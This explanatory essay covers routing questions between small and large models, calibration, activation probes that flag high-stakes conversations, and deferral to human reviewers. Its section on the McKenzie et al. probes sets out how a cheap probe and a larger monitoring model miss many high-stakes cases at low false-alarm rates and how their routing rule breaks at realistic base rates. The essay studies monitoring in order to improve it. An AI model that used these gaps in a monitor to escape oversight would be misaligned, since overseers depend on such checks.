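If the large model can take a third of the questions, an ordinary threshold sends it the group at 0.30. This rule sends the group at 0.60 instead and gains five times as much accuracy, but it leaves the small model to answer the group at 0.30, where it gets 70% of the questions wrong. That is fine if only the two models are available, but if a person is available too, those questions should go to the person.

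Calibration matters more here than with a single tuned threshold, because the rule subtracts one model's confidence from another's and both need the same scale. Calibration cut ECE on held-out data from 0.26 to 0.03 for an image network and from 0.18 to 0.09 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on a multiple-choice exam. In cascades with a 70-billion-parameter Llama, calibrated confidence did better than raw confidence on all five language datasets. On ImageNet, where the small model was already well calibrated, it made almost no difference. (The labels needed for calibration would also let an engineer count how often each model is right in each group, and then nobody needs the confidences to match accuracy.)

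Hao and colleagues score each cascade by the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that it closes, averaged over every possible fraction of questions sent to the large model. Choosing questions at random scores 0.5. Their method scored about 0.70 on the exam and 0.75 on grade-school mathematics, against 0.55 and 0.62 for the best version of a trained router. These results are good evidence that the method picks useful questions to send, but the score doesn't give an error rate for any particular threshold, so an engineer can't use it to work out how many wrong answers the small model would release. The ImageNet cascade's score fell from 0.80 to 0.54 on images with heavy fog, hardly better than chance.

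Outside users of a closed model often have access only to the confidence it states in words. Kale measured this confidence for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. On mathematics, its average AUROC was 0.61 when the models stated it before answering and 0.77 when they stated it afterward. Asking beforehand would avoid having to generate an answer first, but an AUROC of 0.61 is too low to route many questions well.

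### Flagging conversations with high stakes

A wrong answer about a drug dose matters more than one about a film. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built probes that estimate the stakes of a conversation rather than whether the model's answer is right. Their best probes use activations from layer 31 of an 80-layer Llama model. The model computes these activations anyway while responding, so a probe needs about a millionth of the computation of a separate monitoring language model.

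The team trained the probes on synthetic conversations and tested them on six other datasets, where the average AUROC was above 0.91. But at a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor detected 55%.

Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, a far larger share than most services would see. If only 100 of 10,000 conversations were high-stakes, a threshold that allows 1% false alarms would let the probe catch 43 of them and miss 57. It would also flag 99 ordinary conversations, so about 30% of its flags would be correct. Allowing 20% false alarms would catch many more high-stakes conversations but also flag 1,980 ordinary ones, which a larger model can check but a small team of people probably can't.

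McKenzie and colleagues combined the probe with the larger monitor by sending the monitor the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaging the two scores. They used the median because the probe was imperfectly calibrated, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest doubt. The combination often matched a monitor used alone with a half to a third of the compute. For example, one fine-tuned monitor needed to process only 40% of the conversations.

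The median works as a boundary because the test sets were evenly split. If 1% of conversations are high-stakes, the median one is ordinary, and probably obviously so, and the larger monitor would be run on the wrong cases. McKenzie and colleagues advise against using this routing rule in deployment, but their results show that the probe ranks conversations well enough to be a first filter. The right threshold depends on how common high-stakes conversations are and how many conversations the next stage can handle, neither of which AUROC measures.

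Stakes and correctness work better together than either does alone. Deferring is worthwhile when it raises the chance of a right answer by more than the cost of a call, measured in errors. A call that costs as much as 0.05 ordinary errors costs only 0.005 of an error that is ten times as serious. A system could therefore use the stakes probe to set the threshold for deferring and a correctness probe to decide whether an answer meets it, though this combination still needs testing.

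### Deferring to a person

The same rule applies when deferring to a person, with the person's chance of being right in place of the larger model's. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time on both contract questions and questions from one branch of tax law, and a review is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. The reviewing lawyer is right 95% of the time on contracts and 72% of the time on the tax questions, an area she rarely practices. Her review adds 25 points on contracts, which justifies it, but only 2 points on tax, which doesn't. The model's confidence is the same for both, so no confidence threshold can separate them, even with perfect calibration.

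Learning to defer means training the deferral rule on the person's record as well as the model's. For each training case, the engineer needs the model's answer, the person's answer and the correct answer, and then fits a predictor of which cases the person gets right and the model gets wrong. This costs much more than training a rule to defer from one model to another, because someone has to pay people to answer cases that the model could have handled. The record also goes out of date when the staff changes or reviewers' caseloads double.

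Neither Hao and colleagues nor McKenzie and colleagues tested whether a reviewer would do better on the cases their methods flag as doubtful or serious. McKenzie and colleagues mention human review only as a possible second stage.

Reviewers normally see only the cases the system defers, so their corrections provide no information about answers released without review, and a rule trained on those corrections can't learn to catch confident mistakes. Sending reviewers a small random sample of the released answers fixes this. It also provides a direct estimate of the error rate that matters most, the rate among released answers, and doesn't require any assumption about what the confidence means.
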